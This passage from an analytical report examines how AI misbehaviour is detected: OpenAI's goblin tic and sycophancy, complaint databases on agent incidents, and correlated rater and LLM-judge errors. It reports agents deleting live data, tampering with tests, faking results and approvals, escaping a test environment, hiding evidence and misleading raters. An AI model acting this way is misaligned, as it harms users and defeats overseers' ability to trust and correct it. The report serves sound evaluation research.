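### From one personality to later models

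The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but about a third of the mentions of goblins came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions of goblins had risen from 2 to 6 in every 100 Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 2 to 6 in every 10,000 others. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

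It then describes how such a habit can reach later models. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for a model to imitate. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the examples used in the next round of training will also mention goblins more often. OpenAI searched the example data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

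OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data with creature words. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. That drop was to be expected because two thirds of all goblin mentions had come from the Nerdy personality, so it does not test the explanation about the reward. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never offered that personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI says it began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

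OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction against it. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. Wired drew attention to the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

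### How the two cases compare

OpenAI acted on the flattery within three days of starting the rollout and named the reward signal at fault within eight. The goblins were measurable in November 2025, but OpenAI didn't find their cause until after GPT-5.4, at least four months later. OpenAI may have noticed the flattery so quickly partly because the update was extreme. Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

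The quick rollback only partly fixed the problem, because GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. GG stayed in use, and the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of distress. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not establish which version was involved or whether flattery caused the crises, but they suggest that a company can miss serious problems if it mainly responds to the loudest complaints.

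One absurd compliment is enough to make a reader suspect flattery, but measuring how often a model flatters means judging whether each piece of praise was deserved. A single mention of goblins means little, but once somebody suspects the word, a simple search finds every use of it in conversations and training outputs, which made the comparison of reward scores possible. OpenAI would have needed a reliable flattery detector to do the same for HH, and its release process did not include one at the time.

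This partly explains why the evidence against the reward is much stronger for the goblins. OpenAI can show which reward signal scored outputs with creature words higher, and that those words spread as training went on. For the flattery, it offers a plausible mechanism and the timing. The rollback reversed every change at once, so it does not reveal which change was at fault. A better test would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal, but OpenAI has published no such comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they do not say how the teams established this.

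Two facts suggest that the thumbs signal was not the whole cause. First, GG was already sycophantic before the April update added the signal, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too flattering. Second, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, gave a different explanation at the time. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes his post saying that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had found "an antidote". OpenAI also says that changing the system prompt removed much of the harm. The original prompt may have contributed to the flattery, or the new one may have suppressed a habit that came from training. Only OpenAI could have tested this, by restoring the old prompt to the same model.

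### What outsiders could check

OpenAI is the main source for both cases. Rogero's account of the goblins cites only OpenAI's post. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the sycophancy episode relies on publicly reported information, so its agreement with OpenAI about the cause adds little evidence. The New York Times investigation is more independent, because some of its sources spoke without the company's approval, and it contradicts OpenAI about the testers. But those sources were also insiders, and the reporters did not have the training data.

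Outsiders had only a few days to test HH, and the published audits examine other versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-5 in the ordinary chat window. ChatGPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that models from several years all gave more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported experts' view that the problem had no easy fix. If sycophancy is this common, some of it probably comes from training on human approval in general, and the April update made an existing tendency worse.

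Even a well-run outside audit can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that tests of GPT-5 through the API, the interface software developers use, showed the opposite pattern in October 2025 from tests on the same prompts in August. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with Xiaomi, which released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. To compare a model before and after a fix, an auditor has to record the date of every test and, where possible, use a version that does not change.

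Outsiders could see more in the goblin case. Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, plotted how often GPT models used words such as "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" over time. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena confirming that the habit was real and that the site had added no instruction against it. This evidence supports OpenAI's account of the behaviour, but not its finding that the reward was at fault.

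The same post shows how an outside test can mislead. Its author spent about an hour trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins, with little success, mostly using short questions such as asking for a creature beginning with G. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten attempts each. The author, who called the study surface-level, took this as evidence that the goblins did not come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. But ten attempts without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, and the questions were unlike the conversations users had complained about, where goblins appeared as metaphors in the middle of an explanation.

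Outsiders can test OpenAI's explanation without access to the training data. If the Nerdy reward and the recycled examples caused the habit, models that began training after OpenAI removed both should mention goblins far less when no instruction bans the word. Arena's method could detect such a drop. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed evidence up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

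## What public complaints about AI agents can and cannot show

Users' complaints helped alert OpenAI to the flattery and the goblins, and the company could then search its own conversations and training data for a cause. Several outside groups collect complaints in bulk without such access, and news coverage sometimes treats their totals as a measure of how often AI agents misbehave.

### 3,607 reports, 217 labelled as reward hacking

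In July 2026 the project Reward Hacking in the Wild published 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. It gathers posts from X and the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong, and software fault reports from GitHub. A language model sorts them into fourteen categories of misbehaviour. The figures leave out X, which expects others to embed its posts instead of copying them, and include only reports with a confidence score of at least 0.9. The project describes its entries as "Reports, not verified events."

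One report can carry several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. These are the five most common labels and three rarer ones that matter for reward gaming:

| Label | Share of 3,607 | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% | 328 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
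| Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |

The project claims to have compiled over three thousand examples of reward hacking, but its own classifier gave that label to 217. Adding metric spoofing and test tampering, which are also ways of faking a score, gives at most 349 reports, or 9.7%.

The larger number comes from a broader definition of reward hacking, which includes habits the paper attributes to training that selects for high scores from graders. One is apparent-success seeking, where an agent delivers work that only looks finished. Another is overeagerness, where an agent overrides a safeguard to finish a task. The paper argues that agents do this because finishing the task earned more reward in training than respecting the safeguard and leaving the task undone.

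That explanation may be right for many of the cases, but a complaint contains almost no evidence about what training rewarded. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the reward may not have penalized such damage, or the agent may have made an ordinary error, such as misreading the path. The broad definition counts both as reward hacking.

The severity ratings need similar care. The project rates 78.8% of the reports negligible or minor, 17.1% significant, meaning that recovery had a real cost, and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Vaughan (2026), in *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration*, adds the last two and warns programmers that 20.5% of incidents do significant or severe harm. But people probably post about a lost database more readily than about an unwanted edit. If they were ten times as likely to post about a significant or severe incident as about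 a lesser one, only about 2.5% of all incidents would be significant or severe.

### A fivefold rise on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London searched X for a different kind of behaviour, which they call scheming. They define it as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only the covertness or only the conflicting goals, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

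The search found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 reached the pass mark of 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, which means that misbehaviour is more plausible than an everyday error but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is doubtful.

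To check the scoring, two experts and the model rated the same 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only 895 of the 183,420 screened posts, fewer than one in 200, reached the pass mark. If the model wrongly passed just 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, those mistakes would make up about 365 of the 895, and 52 posts are far too few to detect such an error rate.

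CLTR's most noticed finding was the growth in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI does not explain the increase. But neither comparison measures how much people used agents, and several widely used agent products came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, and say their method cannot reliably track changes in tendencies.

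Common Dreams, a news site, reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October. Bordoloi, a columnist for Sify, objects that CLTR's language is stronger than its data support. He has a point about the word "scheming", since CLTR says that limited ability could explain many of the most harmful cases. In one of them, Claude Code ran a command that deleted a live system holding two and a half years of student submissions.

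CLTR has kept counting incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) lists 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) also reported that the number almost doubled from June to July.

These numbers don't fit the headline well. CLTR's first study counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. Subtracting June and July from the yearly total also leaves 1,200 incidents, an average of at least 200 a month for the other months, so June was an unusually quiet month to compare with. Unless the observatory has changed how it counts, July looks more like a return to the spring level than a record.

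### METR's list of documented incidents

METR keeps a much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranks cases within each tier. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involve both overreach and deception.

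None of these cases came from a search of user complaints. METR took 18 from more than 100 cheating solutions it had found in its own evaluations, picking the most interesting after a quick review. Two came from companies that asked not to be named. An LLM agent found the other 24 in public documents, 21 of them in system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. The evidence for a case is often better than a screenshot on X, but which cases get onto the list depends on what companies disclose. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes, and comparing companies by number of entries would penalise the most open one.

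METR compiled its list of incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. METR also let participating companies withdraw silently and redact information.

### The missing denominator

The number of complaints depends on three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{sessions} \times \text{share that go wrong} \times \text{share of those that someone posts}$$

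A rise in reports can come from any of them. The table shows an invented example that starts from CLTR's 65 incidents.

| | October | March, same failure rate | March, half the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sessions that go wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Share of incidents posted | 6.5% | 13% | 13% |
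| Reports | 65 | 325 | 325 |

Reports rise fivefold in both March columns, although the agents are as reliable as they were in October in one column and twice as reliable in the other. A fivefold rise in the failure rate, with use and posting unchanged, would also produce 325 reports.

CLTR's data narrow this down only a little. If the 1.7-fold rise in related posts came entirely from people being more willing to post, agent use would have had to grow about 2.9-fold for the failure rate to stay flat. Developers have the session counts needed to check this, but CLTR does not.

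A different denominator can also reverse a trend. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI incidents. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is not a failure rate either, because the amount of AI news also depends on what interests editors.

### Why successful gaming draws few complaints

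Before a failure appears in a collection of public complaints, a user has to notice it, recognise it as more than a bug, and post about it. Users tend not to notice gaming that works. For example, a function that recognises only 2000 and 2024 as leap years may pass its tests, and its user has no reason to complain until 2028, when they will probably report a date bug rather than gaming.

A deleted folder is much easier to notice than an altered test, which may be why Reward Hacking in the Wild has 622 reports of destructive actions and only 45 of test tampering. Suppose users notice 90% of destructive actions but only 3% of altered tests, and are equally likely to post about either once they notice it. Adjusting for unnoticed cases would then raise the 622 to about 690 and the 45 to 1,500, so test tampering would be more common despite having fewer reports.

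Training may make this worse. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that apparent-success seeking comes mainly from the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If so, the behavior should be strongest on tasks where users also struggle to tell good work from bad. The post presents this as an expectation, not a result.

CLTR's search had the same limitation. It found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, where a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer, but its researchers suggest such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment. METR's list contained no agent that had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. But in a post of 6 October 2026, METR warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. As they get better at this, a low number of complaints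 will be weaker evidence that agents are behaving well.

### Who posts, and what gets counted twice

Programmers who use AI in their daily work posted most of the observatory's 2026 incidents, according to *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* on the Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas. GitHub and Hacker News also attract mainly technical users, so coding failures dominate all the public counts. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may not know that anything went wrong, and people at companies with confidentiality rules often cannot share transcripts. CLTR's search also favours frustrated users, because its search terms include words of shock and fear.

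Publicity can make users more likely to post and teach them what to look for. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The observatory's count nearly doubled that month. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul* mentions growing concern over such incidents alongside the new figures, and warns that data based on posts to X are partial. Nobody has worked out how much of July's rise came from the news and how much from the agents' behaviour. According to *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), CLTR says the spread of AI tools, users' activity and their willingness to report problems affect the figures.

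A popular story also generates duplicate posts. CLTR grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This removed 197 of the 895 posts. The method can also undercount incidents by merging reports from two users who had the same kind of failure in the same month.

Collections can also duplicate one another. The OECD's monitor has an entry called *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), which records CLTR's study as an incident. When the July figures came out, the monitor added another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A total across the databases would therefore include both the incidents and the news about them.

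Labelling also introduces errors. A classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label, and its input is limited to what the user chose to show. Some posts rely on what the model said when its user confronted it. For example, a coding agent called CofounderGPT said it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". A language model that tends to agree with its user will also tend to agree with an accusation, so such a confession is weak evidence of motive. CLTR gives a similar warning about incidents where the main evidence is the model's written reasoning.

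### How drug safety handles the same problem

Drug regulators also depend on voluntary reports, and CLTR compares its collection with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report side effects. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries estimating how much such schemes miss. Researchers looked for side effects intensively, for instance by following hospital patients, and checked how many had been reported. The median estimate was that 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

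That range matters more than the median when estimating the total number of side effects from a count of reports. If 82% of side effects go unreported, 100 reports represent about 560 side effects, but if 98% go unreported, they represent 5,000. And if under-reporting of one drug fell from 98% to 90%, reports would rise fivefold even if no more patients were harmed.

Even serious harm often goes unreported. For specific severe reactions to particular drugs, the median underreporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national programme. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update a 2009 review, which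 found that reporting also depends strongly on what health professionals know and think about it. A training campaign could therefore raise the number of reports even if harm did not increase.

Reports of adverse drug reactions in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Even this rate cannot show that medicines became more dangerous, because it is based on the whole population, not the number of people who took them. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) used a better denominator. It divided voluntary reports about two kinds of eye drops by the number of daily doses sold, and compared the result with the rate in a study that actively looked for side effects.

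An AI developer could do the same with sessions. If an audit of a random sample found serious misbehaviour in 20 of every 10,000 sessions, and users complained about one in every 10,000, users would be reporting about 5% of the cases. If complaints later jumped, the developer could repeat the audit to see whether the rate of misbehaviour or the share reported had changed.

*GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* says that spontaneous reports about drugs can help detect a possible problem but cannot establish what caused it. It describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients had received the drug, attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of those patients had received a placebo. An expert who blames an agent's failure on its reward after reading a screenshot is making a similar judgement with less information.

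### Using complaints to decide what to audit

One well-documented complaint can show that a behaviour occurs in real use. This partly supports the frequency prediction, that gaming found in testbeds carries over to released models at the same rate. In public posts, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found agents that invented trading results and claimed to have saved files they had not saved, but the posts don't show how common this is.

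Complaints can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. In the highest-scoring incident in CLTR's study, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. A benchmark that stops at the maintainer's decision would not have recorded the post.

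Drug regulators decide which complaints to investigate by comparing the share of reports that mention a given side effect for one drug with the share for all other drugs. The same comparison can be made for coding agents. Suppose 12 of 200 complaints about one agent mention altered tests, or 6%, compared with 30 of 3,000 about all the others, or 1%. That sixfold difference is a good reason to audit the first agent for test tampering, and it can be calculated without knowing how many sessions each agent ran. It isn't proof, because one viral post about that agent could have prompted the other 11 complaints.

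Auditors can learn from a complaint what to look for. In one of CLTR's cases, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, deleted files in the process, and claimed afterwards that the message had come from the user. By August the observatory had recorded agents that imitated their users' writing style to grant themselves permission. A developer can look for fabricated approvals in a random sample of sessions by comparing each approval an agent relied on with the messages the user actually sent. This gives a rate of such approvals without requiring a guess about the agent's motives.

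## Raters who make the same mistakes as the training raters

Instead of relying on complaints, a developer can pay new people to rate a random sample of outputs. Even though these people had no part in training, their approval is not an independent check if they make the same mistakes as the earlier raters, whose ratings were used to build the reward. For example, if both groups believe an invented quotation, the new raters will approve outputs that training encouraged.

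### Approval before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answers a question about a story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem (about 34 on average).

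For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other imitated users' votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

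They then recruited people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
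|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. For the Chatbot Arena reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. A developer who had only the panel's ratings would have concluded that training had worked.

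The last column compares the two versions on questions that both got wrong, so the rise in error rates comes from how the model presented its wrong answers rather than from a change in which questions it failed. The raters were also no less careful with the trained model. The freelancers used their full three minutes on both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students and for more than 70% of the freelancers.

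The story raters were poor judges even before training, when they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two options. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. The raters had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. After training, that argument was more consistent and more often contained convincing invented evidence.

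The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. One wrong program passed all four tests a student wrote, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

The programming raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another and at 0.59 with the reward based on two easy tests, but at only 0.49 with the truth. The reward therefore predicted the raters' verdicts better than the truth did, although no rater in the main study had supplied that reward. New raters who check programs in the same way will mostly confirm what the reward has already measured.

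Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true answers. Correctness rose, and the raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the models learned to persuade because of flaws in the reward rather than because of reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the story experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the result. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually could not work out the answer,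 and the reward model could not check it because it never saw the story. The trained model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time and argue for that choice.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they used the newer model without the story, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain, though the original decline also seems to have depended on other details of the setup.

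The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain on this task or repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters also lack time to check long documents.

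This weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading by default. It has less effect on the measurements of the human panel, which show what happened when people rated a model that had learned to sound right from a reward that could not detect factual errors. A released model might have been trained under similar conditions on some tasks, especially those whose answers are hard to check, but the experiment does not show how often this happens.

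*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the general pattern but did not repeat the experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. On a set of marketplace conversations, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common. These included unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

*The Policy Cliff* cites the results of Wen and colleagues as an example of a sudden jump in behaviour, which would support the threshold prediction. Comparing a model before and after training can't show that the change was sudden, because a gradual change would produce the same two measurements.

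### What agreement between raters hides

Suppose two raters each miss 20% of gamed outputs. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

where $m$ is the share each misses. With $m = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$ this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many. Once the first rater has missed an output, the second misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%.

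The raters' votes do not reveal which case applies. Imagine that the two raters judge 1,000 outputs and never flag a clean one. Both flag 72, each flags 8 that the other clears, and both clear the remaining 912. All three rows below would produce exactly these votes:

| Gamed outputs | Missed by each rater | Missed by both | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 12 | 0.5 |
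| 200 | 60% | 112 | 0.83 |

The raters agree on 98.4% of the outputs in every row. The rows differ in how many of the 912 outputs that both raters cleared were gamed, which can't be determined from the ratings. A developer who assumes the raters make mistakes independently will choose the first row. The second rater flagged 72 of the first rater's 80, so each seems to catch 90% of gamed outputs, and the estimated total is 80/0.9, or about 89. If the second row is correct, this estimate puts the raters' miss rate at half its true value and overlooks 11 of the 12 gamed outputs that both missed.

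In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method for estimating raters' accuracy without known answers. It starts from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then gives more weight to the raters who look more reliable, revises the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. The method assumes that, among items with the same true answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another. If several raters share a mistake, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the method may give them more weight.

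*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) considers raters whose errors can depend on one another in any way. Without further assumptions, their votes are compatible with a range of possible accuracies. Measuring disagreement does not reveal when all the raters are wrong, either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common disagreement score is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

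### How much language models' mistakes overlap

Developers increasingly replace the second rater with an LLM judge, or with a panel of judges from different companies. Whether this helps depends on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. How often the judges agree is a poor measure of that overlap, because two unrelated models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly will agree about 81% of the time, mostly because both are right.

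Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that subtracts this expected agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models in the example gave the same answer 90% of the time, $\kappa$ would be (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. A $\kappa$ of zero means the models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

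Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because more accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. When the same questions were multiple choice, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

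Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured more directly how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. This helps explain favouritism among judges, because a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same company.

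Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Newer work confirms this for recent judges, using a formula that converts a panel's average error correlation $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
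| Models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The first and last rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested judges on pairs of responses where the better one was known. The three strongest models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors correlated about as strongly across different companies' models as among three Gemini models. The paper also tested whether training on preferences causes the overlap. A short training run on three small models lowered the correlation slightly, so the cause remains unclear.

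The middle row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. On this dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was correct 70.7% of the time and a simple majority vote 72.0%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

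Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the language models. But the correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, so an error that most of them made would count as correct. The test therefore can't detect the kind of error that raters made in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Panels of judges can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a majority vote among three or four models from different developers picked correct answers better than trained reward models did, and that a split vote is a good sign that an answer needs more work. It also found that when the models share a misconception, as on some graduate-level science questions, they agree on a wrong answer, and no check based on agreement can catch the error.

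### Ways to make the check more independent

More time should help when raters are skimming, as the freelancers had to. The people who set the correct answers to the story questions had no time limit, so the experiment rests on the assumption that unhurried readers do better. But Wen and colleagues did not test raters at several time limits, so their results don't show how much of the rise in accepted wrong answers would disappear if raters had ten minutes or thirty.

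Tools help raters less when the training reward already covers the checks they run. The students could run any test, but they chose simple ones, the kind the model had learned to pass. The same programs failed many of the benchmark's 34 or so tests. For a coding model trained on visible tests, raters would need a test suite written by somebody else, or a tool that generates unusual inputs, to check behavior the reward did not cover.

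Wen and colleagues also did not compare raters with different expertise. METR's maintainers rejected about four in ten patches that had passed the automated tests, which is encouraging, but nobody measured which bad patches all the maintainers would have accepted. Hossain and colleagues' results with language models as judges are a partial analogy. The errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only about 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, though, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Raters with different skills add independent evidence, but that gain can be lost if they are much less accurate.

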